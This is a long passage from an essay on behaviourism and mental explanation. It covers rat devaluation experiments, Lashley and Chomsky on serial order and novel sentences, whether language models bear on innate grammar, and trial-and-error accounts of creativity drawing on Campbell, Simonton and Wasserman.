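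A behaviourist can reply that the unfed rats did receive some reward. Ormrod notes that they too improved somewhat over the days without food. Perhaps getting out of the maze was itself a reward, in which case the rats could have been acquiring habits of turning correctly all along, with little incentive to hurry. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, who tried to calculate the probability of each response, had the means to explain the sudden change. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes how their theories used quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, each tied to observable events. If performance depends on habit multiplied by incentive, a rat with well-formed habits but almost no incentive will perform poorly, and a single meal can greatly improve its performance by the next day.

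This explanation doesn't need a map, so the experiment is weaker evidence for maps than for learning that does not show in behaviour. But it does need an inner condition that the rat carries from one day to the next and that affects its behaviour once there is food. Tolman's own views don't clearly support either side. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) warns that reading his early talk of "purpose" and "cognition" as modern cognitive psychology is anachronistic, although he did write of animals forming a "representation" of the likely results of an act.

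### Rats whose food became unpleasant

In later experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) came closer to testing whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

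Adams and Dickinson then gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the other half an aversion to the free food. In such experiments, researchers create the aversion by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats the food, which makes it ill. Finally, Adams and Dickinson let the rats press the lever again, but gave them neither food.

The test had to be run without food. If the lever had delivered the unpleasant food, the rats could have stopped pressing because pressing now had a bad consequence, as the law of effect predicts. Without food, both groups had the same experience of pressing, in training and in the test. Both had also developed an aversion, and when Adams and Dickinson later retrained the animals with food, they confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Yet in both experiments, the rats averse to the food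 they had worked for pressed less than the others.

So the rats had learned more than a tendency to press when they saw the lever. They had retained something about which food pressing produced, and it combined with what they later learned about that food. This inner state is a modest example of a representation, because it concerns a particular food that is not present and affects whether the rat acts to get it.

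Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and call behaviour a habit when it no longer depends on the present value of its outcome. Adams reported in 1982 that after long training, rats pressed a lever for food much as before even when the food had become unpleasant. Habits also form more readily when pressing faster produces little extra food than when every additional press brings the next pellet closer.

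The law of effect therefore describes the lever pressing of an overtrained rat quite well. An observer who watched only the training could not tell this rat from one that presses because it wants the food, since both press the same lever for the same food. Similarly, a songwriter might use a familiar cadence out of habit or because he wants the verse to sound finished, and the notes would be identical. To tell which, we would have to change what he wanted and see whether he still wrote the cadence.

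### How far a behaviourist can explain the result

One alternative explanation is a conditioned reflex. Because the lever is close to where food arrives, a rat might learn to react excitedly to the whole area, as Pavlov's dog did to the metronome. Making the food unpleasant could weaken that reaction and so reduce pressing, even if the rat had no idea what the lever was for.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that this is probably partly true. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order, which was reversed for half of the rats. The sequence earned a sugar solution in a single 30-minute session. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after that session, and the other eight received it six hours later, a delay that had left the sugar's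 value intact in earlier experiments. The two groups had worked at similar rates during the session, performing each action between about five and a half and seven times per minute.

The next day, with nothing to drink, the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test while the rest got water. The rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the first action less than those given water, but the second just as often.

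Balleine and colleagues concluded that actions close to the reward depend on a Pavlovian process, while more distant ones depend on how valuable the animal has found the reward to be. A rat seems to stop taking the first step towards the sugar only after tasting it and discovering that it is now nasty. Different processes controlled the two steps, which had looked like parts of a single routine.

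A choice experiment by Robert Rescorla, which Balleine and colleagues describe, is harder to explain as a reflex. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. After he paired one of these rewards with illness, the rats performed the action that had produced it less often. A general dislike of the feeding area would not explain why they avoided one action more than the other in the same box. An association between the lever and a particular food might explain it, but the rats would still have retained which food went with the lever and which with the chain.

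Skinner could reply more generally that the lever training and the illness both belong to the rat's history, so a psychologist can state a law relating them to the pressing without mentioning expectations. He could accept that something in the rat connects the two episodes, since he told Blanshard that "the organism is not empty", but he would leave it to physiologists to study.

Such a law is possible, and in one respect the experiments are weaker than a true intervention test. Making a rat ill adds to its history, so no one has altered its inner state while keeping its whole history fixed. Adams and Dickinson held constant only the history of the lever. Their result counts against any theory on which the past consequences of pressing determine how much the rat will press, but not against the broader claim that the environment as a whole determines behaviour.

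But we can infer little from that broader claim about which law to expect. In *Black box inference*, Sober asks when data justify postulating a variable between the environment and behaviour, and the rats seem to be one kind of case where they do. If a single inner state records that the pellets are bad, then making a rat ill after it eats pellets should affect everything it has learned to do for them, including actions the experimenter has not yet tested. Someone who only collects links between past events and present behaviour has to discover each of these effects separately. Knowing about the inner state may not change the law, but it can let us predict the likely law before we measure it.

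A behaviourist can accept that ideas cause what a composer or scientist writes. *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* argues that Skinner's research programme does not depend on treating mental explanations as empty, and that the position in his earlier writings is compatible with the basic claims of cognitive psychology.

### What Blanshard wanted from ideas

Blanshard held that conscious ideas, as distinct from brain events, guide what a person writes. The rat experiments support the existence of inner states that guide action, but they do not bear on whether those states are conscious or more than physical.

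Blanshard saw that the main threat to his view was epiphenomenalism, the theory that brain events cause conscious events and conscious events cause nothing. In *The Limits of Naturalism* (1970), he suspected that most physiologists of his day accepted it, whether or not they knew the word. On this theory, Beethoven's brain produced both the next bar and his feeling that the music required it, and the feeling never caused him to add the bar.

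This is the same common-cause arrangement, but inside the head. The comparison with the engine doesn't help against it, because the brain event corresponds to the engine. The intervention test doesn't help either. To apply it, an experimenter would have to remove Beethoven's conscious feeling while leaving the brain event that produced it unchanged, which is impossible if the brain event is sufficient for the feeling.

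Blanshard conceded that the strange consequences of epiphenomenalism made it improbable but did not disprove it, and he offered further arguments, including one about inference. Suppose someone thinks that either a group or Oswald killed President Kennedy, and that no group was involved. He then thinks that Oswald did it. A thousand other thoughts could have come to him, and Blanshard held that this one came because the first two entail it, so their content helped to determine it. He thought that a purely physical process in the brain, not guided by evidence or relevance, could reach the right conclusion only by luck.

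But a pocket calculator shows 12 after someone enters 7 + 5 because engineers arranged its circuits so that the physical steps would follow the rules of arithmetic. Evolution and schooling might likewise have arranged a brain so that its steps often follow the rules of logic. Blanshard's argument shows that any good explanation of reasoning must account for the fit between logic and what people think next, but not that consciousness produces the fit.

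He also argued that epiphenomenalists refute themselves by arguing, because they intend to persuade us and assume that this intention affects what they say. They can answer that the brain state underlying the intention, rather than the intention itself, causes their speech. This answer is consistent, though uncomfortable to believe about one's own conversation.

A simpler possibility is that a conscious idea affects behaviour by being a brain state, in which case it has all the effects that the brain state has. Place defended a view of this kind by pointing to lightning, which is a motion of electric charges even though the word "lightning" doesn't mean that. Blanshard replied that the flash we see is an experience caused by the charges, so it can't be the charges themselves. He also said that a pain could not be a motion of particles, since it makes no sense to ask how fast a pain is going.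 But perhaps that question only sounds senseless, just as asking for the voltage of a flash would have before anyone knew about electricity.

The claim that ideas guide writing therefore doesn't establish Blanshard's conclusion. He still needs reasons to think that ideas are distinct from brain states and that they do something brain states don't. The first makes the second harder to support, because the more completely he separates Newton's idea from Newton's brain, the less clear it is how the idea could have moved Newton's hand.

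He also wrote that in artistic creation the emerging work somehow directs its own completion. A present representation of a future result can do this without any influence from the future, and a rat that works for sugar seems to have such a representation. But the rat had tasted sugar before, while Beethoven had not heard the symphony he was writing, so memory of an earlier outcome can't be all that guided him.

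## Novel sentences and long-range structure

People constantly say and understand sentences they have never met before. René Descartes thought that no machine could do this. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he allowed that someone might build a machine that pronounced words, and even cried out that it was being hurt when touched in a certain place. But he held that it would never arrange words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He argued that a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action and that nobody could fit in enough parts to deal with every situation in life, whereas reason is a universal instrument that serves on any occasion.

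Behaviourists think a learner acquires its responses through training, so no builder has to put them all in beforehand. But training, too, covers a limited number of cases, and a composer or a theorist has to go beyond them while keeping a great many parts in order at once.

### Finger strokes and slips of the tongue

Watson explained such order by chains of reflexes. Karl Lashley, whose recordings of tongue movements had once seemed to support Watson, rejected this explanation in a 1951 paper. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) describe his three main lines of evidence in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. Movements can continue without sensation from the moving limb, as Graham Brown had found in cats. Some sequences are too fast for sensation to guide them. And people's mistakes suggest that they prepare later parts of a sequence in advance.

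Lashley's best-known figure is that a musician's finger strokes can reach sixteen per second, even in passages where the order of the fingers keeps changing. That leaves about 62 milliseconds between strokes. If the strokes formed a chain, with each one triggering the next, a signal would have to travel from the finger to the spinal cord or brain and select the next finger, and a command would have to travel back down the arm, all in that time. But even the quickest deliberate response to a touch takes more than 100 milliseconds. Some hand reflexes are faster, but they mainly correct a stretched muscle and don't choose between fingers. The pianist must therefore start sending the next command before the last stroke can affect it. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* makes the same point about typing.

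Lashley pointed out that a player sight-reading quickly can't read the notes of an arpeggio one by one, and a pianist who plays from memory has no printed notes at all. Both cases count against the view that the printed notes are the stimuli.

He also composed a sentence in which the sound "right" occurs six times, once at the end of "mill-wright" and in five other senses, including a ceremony, an entitlement and the act of writing. The speaker's mouth makes much the same movement each time, yet different words follow, so the movement alone can't determine what comes next. Mistakes in speech suggest what else is involved. When people accidentally swap two words, both are usually nouns or both are verbs. The word that comes out too early must already have been available, and the speaker seems to have had a place ready for a word of that kind.

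Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a plan as a memory for what is to come, which doesn't require a little person in the head any more than ordinary memory does. People take longer to begin a longer sequence, as one would expect if they prepare much of it beforehand. The psychologists concluded from one experiment that people make a new plan by altering the one they have just used. Students recited the first few letters of the alphabet over and over, stressing every other letter. They found this harder with an odd number of letters, because the stress on each letter then changed from one round to the next, and hardest with three.

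All this counts heavily against Watson, but less against Skinner, who didn't think that each operant needed a trigger. Animals can learn a sequence through rewards. In a task called a simultaneous chain, an animal sees several items together and has to touch them in a fixed order. It gets a reward only if it completes the sequence, and any error ends the trial. With seven items, random guessing would succeed about once in 5,040 attempts, yet monkeys have learned such lists. Nothing on the screen indicates which item comes next, so the monkey has to keep track of how far it has got. Although its training history explains how it learned the order, some inner record of its position helps explain how it carries out the sequence.

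### Chomsky's dilemma

Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, drew on Lashley's paper, but his main argument concerned Skinner's vocabulary. The words "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in an experiment with a lever. Chomsky argued that with those meanings they apply to almost nothing that people say, and that with looser meanings they merely replace familiar words such as "refer", "want" and "believe" without explaining anything more.

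Chomsky's most famous example is a painting. Skinner had said that when someone looks at a picture and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the picture control the response. Chomsky observed that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or might have asked whether a companion remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could attribute each remark to a different property of the picture, since a picture has as many properties as we have ways of describing it. But he would be choosing the property after hearing the remark, so an experimenter could not have identified the "stimulus" beforehand.

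Proper names raise a similar problem. Skinner held that the person or thing named controls the use of a name, but Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without encountering the man or the city.

Chomsky thought the term "reinforcement" was even worse. Skinner wrote that an author may be reinforced because his words will reach readers over centuries, and an artist by the effects of his work on other people. Yet the artist may not be there to see those effects, and in some of Skinner's examples the reinforcing event is only imagined. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants, likes or hopes for Y, and that it blurred the differences between wanting, liking and hoping.

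Chomsky made a similar objection to Skinner's account of scientific confirmation. For Skinner, to confirm a statement was to strengthen it, and he counted loudness, speed and repetition among the signs of strength. Chomsky replied that, read literally, this meant we could confirm a theory by aiming machine guns at a crowd and ordering it to shout the theory. The example is unfair to Skinner, who was thinking of evidence from geology and genetics, but it shows the difference between making people likely to say something and giving them good reason to believe it, a distinction Skinner needed but had no term for.

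Chomsky acknowledged that conditioning in the strict sense can affect speech. In many experiments, people produced more plural nouns when the experimenter said "good" after each one, usually without noticing what was happening. But they already knew the nouns, and Chomsky doubted that the result revealed much about ordinary conversation.

Chomsky thought that new sentences were a deeper difficulty for behaviourism. Newspaper readers understand many sentences unlike any they have seen before, and can spot misprints in them. Behaviourists said that readers generalise from similar sentences, but Chomsky asked what the similarity was. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" has the same visible pattern as "Marking papers can be a nuisance". Without "can", however, the first becomes "Struggling artists *are* a nuisance" and the second "Marking papers *is* a nuisance". A reader who knew only the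 visible pattern could not tell which verb each sentence needs. This is also a problem for Skinner's suggestion that a speaker first produces the main words and then adds a grammatical frame, because the two original sentences have the same frame.

Chomsky proposed instead that each speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language. He admitted that linguists could not yet precisely describe the processes involved. He was also more cautious about inheritance than his later reputation suggests: he wrote in the review that children's ability to work out a language may be largely innate, or may develop through learning or the maturation of the nervous system.

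### MacCorquodale's reply

The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published the best-known behaviourist reply in 1970. He argued that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis that the processes found in animal experiments also operate in human speech. He thought psychologists should test it, and that Chomsky was wrong to treat the lack of evidence as a refutation. MacCorquodale also complained that the review attacked views Skinner didn't hold. The complaint has some merit, since Chomsky spent several pages on evidence that animals can learn without satisfying a drive such as hunger, even though he mentioned in passing that Skinner had rejected the drive theory.

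A defender of Skinner can also make the painting example less damaging. As with the sailfish and the guns, an experimenter could hang the picture crooked for some visitors and count their remarks, and would know the condition before anyone spoke. We could similarly make "reinforcement" more precise by finding out which musical endings a songwriter will repeatedly press a key to hear. We could then predict that she will use them in her own songs. The prediction could fail, so the claim that composers write what they find reinforcing needn't be empty.

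This is a good answer to the charge that Skinner's terms can never be more than paraphrases, but it doesn't justify his confidence in using them. He had written that the basic processes of verbal behaviour were "now fairly well understood", which is a much stronger claim than a hypothesis offered for testing.

Such experiments might also show why a visitor mentions the picture's angle rather than its origin, but not how she can complain about it in a sentence she has never heard, or how her companion understands that sentence. To explain this, a behaviourist needs a definite account of how experience with old sentences enables people to produce and understand new ones.

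### What a window of preceding words leaves out

On one definite account, each word depends on the few words before it. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) examines models of this kind, which go back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. In 1913 Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants. About 43 per cent were vowels, but the figure was 66 per cent after a consonant and 13 per cent after a vowel, so knowing one letter helps to predict the next.

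The same method works with words. One counts how often each word follows a given sequence in English, then produces new text by choosing words with those probabilities. The results improve as the sequence gets longer. A sample in which each word was chosen based on the four before it includes "was insane especially in dreary rooms where they have some books to buy". Any five words in a row sound like English, but the text as a whole doesn't develop a coherent thought.

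Grammar can also depend on words much further back. Here is a slight variant of Miller and Chomsky's example:

> The people who rang and offered to rent your house when you go away next year are from California.

The verb has to be "are" because the subject is "people". If the sentence began "The person", the verb would have to be "is". The fourteen words between subject and verb are the same in both cases, so a model that uses only the last fourteen words must make the same prediction for both. A window of fifteen words would solve this case, but would fail if "yesterday" were added after "rang". Since a speaker can always add another clause between the subject and verb, no fixed window is long enough for every sentence.

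Music has dependencies over far greater distances. Bach's *Goldberg Variations* begin with an aria, continue through thirty variations and end with the aria again. The variations keep the aria's bass line and harmony but not its melody. A window long enough to contain one variation would be enough to continue the bass pattern into the next, but it would no longer contain the melody that has to return at the end, forty minutes or more after the opening. Skinner could reply that a composer can turn back to the first page of the score, but the composer still has to do so at the right moment, and he can't tell from the closing bars of the thirtieth variation that it is the last.

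Longer windows also require much more learning. With a vocabulary of *D* words and a window of *k* words, there are up to *D*<sup>*k*</sup> sequences, and the model must learn what follows each one. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words and a window of 15 give 10<sup>45</sup> sequences. Miller and Chomsky considered a more generous estimate, in which the learner keeps track of kinds of word and only about four kinds can occur at each point. That reduces the number to 4<sup>15</sup>, or roughly a billion. They thought it absurd to suppose that a child learns a billion values in a childhood of a hundred million seconds (a little over three years), since the child would have to learn ten values every second, day and night.

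People have limited memories too, as Miller and Chomsky emphasised, so a model of a speaker needn't handle sentences of every possible length. They objected that this kind of model breaks down on sentences that people find easy, and that nobody could learn it in time. But their calculation of the learning time assumes that the learner stores a separate value for each sequence and needs separate experience to learn each one. Descartes made a similar assumption when he said that a machine would need a particular arrangement of parts for each action.

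### What language models have changed

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Training slightly adjusts its numerical parameters after each prediction to make the correct continuation more probable. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that few researchers expected this to work as well as it has. In 2011, one of the best models still generated text about "consistent street forests". As late as 2015, some linguists maintained that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the relevant structures.

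A probable string of words isn't necessarily grammatical, so testing a model's grammar takes some care. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second uses rarer words. A better test changes only the grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few cases of this kind, while people produce the right form about 85 per cent of the time. Other experiments have found that neural networks can handle clauses inside clauses, which earlier statistical models could not.

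Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Futrell and Mahowald note that a model that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Experimenters can rule out the possibility that a model succeeds this way by putting more words between the subject and the verb.

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, attributes much of the improvement to a mechanism called attention, which lets the prediction of a word depend on particular words far back in the text. He asked ChatGPT for a story about an ant sinking an aircraft carrier. It named the ants' leader Alex, and dozens of words later it used the name again where it fit the story.

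These models still have a window, though a very long one. Unlike the models of 1963, they don't keep a separate entry for each sequence. The same parameters process every sentence, so training on one sentence can change the predictions for many others. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than Miller and Chomsky thought a child could learn, but it didn't need a separate example to learn each one. Their calculation is a good argument against learning language as a table of sequences, but it doesn't rule out learning language from statistics in some other way.

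Descartes's test no longer separates machines from people either. Language models now give a relevant answer to almost anything anyone types, without a separate mechanism for each question.

Piantadosi draws much larger conclusions. He thinks the models undermine virtually every strong claim that grammar is innate, and that they are themselves theories of language. To explain the second claim, he imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist could write a formula that includes both possibilities:

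*F* = *α* × 1/*r* + (1 − *α*) × 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>

If the measurements fit best when *α* is close to 0, they support the inverse-square law. Adjusting the parameter has therefore selected a theory. Piantadosi argues that training a network does the same thing on an enormous scale, searching through possible theories of language for one that predicts text well.

The linguist Stefan Müller, who is not a follower of Chomsky, denies that a language model is a linguistic theory. One possible reason is that the physicist in the gravity example knows what *α* means before he measures anything and can state the law he finds, whereas nobody can read a grammar off a model's billions of parameters. Piantadosi himself says that finding out how the models' representations work is a substantial scientific task. Other critics compare networks with the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which could reproduce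 almost any planetary motion and so revealed little about why planets move as they do. Futrell and Mahowald don't consider the models complete theories of language, but they think linguists can learn a great deal from experiments on them.

If a network with no built-in grammar learns to produce new, well-formed sentences, then novelty and long-range structure don't by themselves prove that grammar must be innate. This holds even if we understand very little about how the network works, and whether or not it counts as a theory.

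### Experience, reinforcement and inner structure

*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?*, a 2025 preprint, argues that these models show that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial part. The evidence for these two claims is very different. Neither claim implies a third that people often associate with Skinner, that a speaker doesn't need structured inner states.

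The claim about experience has the most support, at least for English and other languages with huge amounts of text online. Its implications for children are less certain, because a typical large model trains on hundreds of billions of words or pieces of words, while a child has heard perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asked researchers to train models on no more than a hundred million words. Its organisers reported that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, which weakens the objection about the amount of text. But the entries could go through the same text many times, and their designers had chosen the learning method carefully, so the result doesn't show that children learn in the same way or from experience alone.

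The case for reinforcement is much weaker. Developers use human ratings to improve the answers chat systems give, but GPT-2 learned subject–verb agreement from prediction alone. Calling every correction of a prediction "reinforcement" would stretch the word in the way Chomsky objected to. In this respect the models fit his review better than they fit *Verbal Behavior*. He pointed out that an immigrant's child may learn a new language perfectly from other children in the street, and that children pick up words from television and from listening to adults, without anyone carefully rewarding each improvement.

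The models provide evidence against accounts that do without inner structure. Piantadosi reviews studies that found patterns in the internal states of trained networks resembling the tree diagrams linguists draw to show which words belong together. The more tree-like a model's processing was, the better it handled new cases. Nobody built these patterns in; they apparently developed because keeping track of a sentence's structure helps to predict its next word. This is how a network could learn to connect "people" with a verb fifteen words later. Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that the network uses it; researchers need the intervention test to show that.

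## Trial, error and selection as an explanation of creativity

Composers mostly use familiar notes and chords, and theorists familiar terms. The hard part is finding a good arrangement among an enormous number of bad ones. Critics of behaviourism doubt that anyone could do this by trying things blindly and keeping what works, because nobody lives long enough to try enough arrangements. The behaviourists' best reply is that natural selection has produced eyes and wings from variations that nobody planned.

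### A creative mind as an explanation

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), Arthur Koestler argued that habit alone can't produce original work. He described a skill as a set of fixed rules and all the moves they allow. A chess player who looks at a bishop on an empty board sees the diagonals it could move along. A pianist improvising on a tune has far more freedom, but still keeps to the rules of the scale. Koestler thought that someone who stays within one such system can perform only familiar kinds of task. He argued that original ideas come from joining two previously separate systems, which he called bisociation. In one of his examples, Gutenberg arrived at the printing press by combining the seal, which leaves a copy of its design in wax, with the wine press, whose power he had seen at a grape harvest.

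Koestler considered the behaviourist view of people as conditioned automata "depressingly true up to a point", and thought creativity began beyond that point. But he also wrote in *The Act of Creation* that creation selects, reshuffles and combines existing facts, ideas and skills rather than making something out of nothing. Watson had said something similar about poets, who he thought move words about until a new pattern turns up, but Koestler added a mind that finds the right things to combine.

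In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 25* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2023), Skinner replied to Koestler that "a creative mind explains nothing". He argued that we bring in the mind to do what we think the body can't, and then have to explain how the mind does it, which is the original problem in a more difficult form.

Calling Gutenberg's successful pairing of ideas a bisociation doesn't explain how he found it. If he knew a thousand things, he could have paired them in 499,500 ways, and nearly all of the pairs would have been useless.

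Skinner meant his complaint to cover all mental explanations, but the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Skinner skinned* (1978) that it doesn't. Dennett agreed that psychologists can't explain intelligence by putting something equally intelligent inside the head. But they can begin with an intelligent part and break it into parts that each do less, until the remaining parts are simple enough for a machine. A composer's mind might include one process that suggests continuations, another that stores the theme, and another that checks whether a continuation fits it. None of these processes could compose anything by itself, so the explanation would make progress.

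Dennett also gave an example that is hard to explain without beliefs and wants. A man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet when a stranger points a gun at him and demands it. Nobody has ever rewarded him for doing this. Skinner would have to say that handing over the wallet belongs to some broader class of rewarded behaviour, but when people threatened the man in the past, apologising may have usually worked. Dennett thought the man had learned a more general lesson, that to stay safe he should do what he believes the person threatening him wants.

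Such descriptions can be informative even if they don't specify the mechanism. In the introduction to *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) pointed out that a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten o'clock without sharing a physical feature that explains it. Similarly, people with different brains can share a belief, and knowing what they believe helps us predict what they will do.

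Dennett's argument removes Skinner's general reason for rejecting mental explanations. But Skinner's own explanation of creativity could still be right, and Koestler hadn't supplied the simpler parts that would make his explanation a real alternative.

### Selection without foresight

Skinner hoped to explain originality as Darwin had explained the eye. In 1802 the theologian William Paley had argued that an eye, like a telescope, must have an intelligent maker. Darwin replaced the maker with a process in which animals inherit variations that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Krispin (2026), in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, quotes passages in which Skinner applied the same reasoning to art, mathematics and science. Skinner insisted only that variations in behaviour needn't be related to the consequences that later select them, not that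 they were strictly random.

Skinner thought people resisted explaining creativity by trial, error and selection because they were attached to an old belief. In his lecture on having a poem, he found it strange that we have stopped believing that a creative mind made the world but fight so hard to keep believing that one makes a poem (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 26*, 2023).

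In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Wasserman (2025) develops Skinner's comparison using Darwin's work on domestic animals. Darwin thought that whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail did not foresee the modern fantail. Breeders kept the birds they liked best, and over many generations their choices produced a bird that none of them had planned. Wasserman believes that inventions often come about in the same way.

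The pigeon breeders show that people can create something complicated without picturing it in advance, but not that they can do so without mental states, because each breeder saw the birds and preferred some to others.

### How many tries a search needs

Suppose a composer wants a melody of 20 notes and can choose each note from 12 pitches. Even if we ignore rhythm, there are 12<sup>20</sup> possible melodies, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If only one will do, and he makes up whole melodies at random and learns only whether each is right or wrong, he will need that many tries on average.

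Now suppose he can judge each note separately and keep the ones that are right. Each try has a 1 in 12 chance of getting a given note right, so he needs an average of 12 tries per note, or 20 × 12 = 240 tries for all 20 notes. If he can judge only groups of four notes, he needs 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 tries for each of the five groups.

| What the composer can judge | Average number of tries | Time at one try per second |
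|---|---|---|
| Only the whole melody | 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 120 trillion years |
| Each group of four notes | 103,680 | About 29 hours |
| Each note | 240 | 4 minutes |

The composer guesses blindly in all three cases, but the cases differ in how much of a failed attempt he can keep. Natural selection can also keep partial improvements, since an animal with a slightly better eye may leave more descendants even if the eye is still poor. So the enormous number of possible melodies doesn't by itself rule out trial and error.

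The calculation also overstates the difficulty because it allows for only one acceptable melody. If a trillion melodies were good enough, a composer who could judge only whole melodies would need about 3.8 billion tries, which would still take about 120 years of nonstop work.

Whether trial and error can explain a real achievement depends largely on whether the person can recognise partial success. Someone picking out "Yankee Doodle" on a harp can judge every note because he already knows the tune. In a new melody, whether a note is good depends on the notes around it. An F sharp may sound like a mistake until the next bar changes key. But a composer can often hear that an opening is promising before he has finished the piece, so he can probably judge groups of notes and not only whole melodies.

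Researchers can learn more from each trial in some kinds of work than in others. Thomas Edison could measure how long each filament lasted in an electric lamp, and a filament that failed might still meet some of his requirements. Kepler could measure how far a theory's predictions for Mars were from the observations. One circular orbit was wrong by as much as eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He could tell from this error that the theory was wrong, but not that he should try an ellipse. A mathematician can check that each step of a proof is valid, but may not find out until much later that a valid step led away from the theorem.

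### What "blind" means

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known general account of creativity as trial and error, which he called blind variation and selective retention. In his view, people produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep the successful ones.

Campbell did not derive this idea from Darwin. Simonton (2022) notes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell's paper doesn't cite Darwin. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar idea in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. A family friend recommended Bain's book to Darwin, who bought it but never read it.

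Campbell did not say that blind ideas must be random, though Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's main defender since the 1980s, admits that he once presented them that way. A person who works through a list of every possibility can be just as blind as one who picks from it at random, because neither knows which item will succeed.

Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, so Simonton has proposed a definition using three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

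- *p* is the probability that the person will produce the idea at the outset.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person already knows about its usefulness when he produces it.

An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is low. Simonton then defines its creativity as:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

For an unlikely and very useful idea, *p* might be 0.1 and *u* 0.9. If the person had an informed hunch that it would work, so that *v* is 0.5, its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. If he did not know at all whether it would work, its creativity rises to 0.81. If he knew it would, its creativity is zero. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula is therefore never creative, however odd the answer, because the mathematician knows beforehand that the formula works.

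This makes the most creative ideas blind by definition, and Simonton acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology. It also makes blindness compatible with a great deal of expertise. A chemist might know enough to rule out all but five of five million compounds, and know that one of the five must work. When she tries the first, *v* is about 0.2, so her choice is 80 per cent blind on Simonton's measure, even though she has already used her knowledge to narrow the search a millionfold.

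Simonton knows that experts rule out hopeless ideas in this way. No modern chemist would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. He considers the point trivial, because an idea that an expert rightly dismisses isn't creative. That may be reasonable in a definition of creativity, but it leaves out what matters most for the objection about time. Ruling out hopeless ideas could reduce the number of compounds to test from five million, which nobody could test by hand, to five, which anyone could.

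### The violin and *Guernica*

Wasserman's most detailed evidence comes from violins, where Nia and colleagues measured the sound-holes of 470 instruments. Over several centuries, makers replaced the simple round openings of medieval fiddles with the long, curved f-holes of the great Italian violins, which made the instruments louder. The changes were so gradual that the researchers thought they could have begun as accidents of workmanship, with makers then copying the louder instruments more often.

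Chitwood found a related pattern in the outlines of violins, which experts don't think greatly affect the sound. The outlines of most instruments by famous makers fell into four groups. Chitwood suggested that apprentices copied small peculiarities from their masters, much as a chance variation can become common in an isolated population of animals.

Wasserman concludes that trial and error is a more likely explanation of the modern violin than planning. The evidence makes it unlikely that a medieval maker imagined a Stradivarius and worked towards it. But a maker who noticed that a longer hole gave a louder sound, and deliberately made the next one a little longer, would also leave a record of gradual change. We can't tell from the instruments whether each small change was an accident or an idea. The violin also developed over centuries through the work of many people, whereas a composer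 has to finish a symphony within one lifetime.

The sketches for Picasso's *Guernica* are closer to what we need, because they record one person's work over a few weeks. Simonton found that the sketches of each figure did not steadily approach the version in the painting. Picasso tried several versions and sometimes went back to an earlier one. Wasserman quotes Simonton's conclusion that Picasso "could not see where he was going until after he got there".

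The psychologist Robert Weisberg interpreted the sketches differently. The first ones, from 1 May 1937, already contain the bull, the horse and the woman leaning out with a lamp. Picasso had used similar figures in his etching *Minotauromachy* two years earlier. Weisberg also found that Picasso concentrated first on the overall composition and then on individual figures.

The two interpretations are largely compatible. Picasso seems to have known early on roughly what the painting would contain, and to have learned by drawing which version of each figure he preferred. That learning was blind in Simonton's sense, but he was choosing among a few versions of a horse, not among everything he could have drawn.

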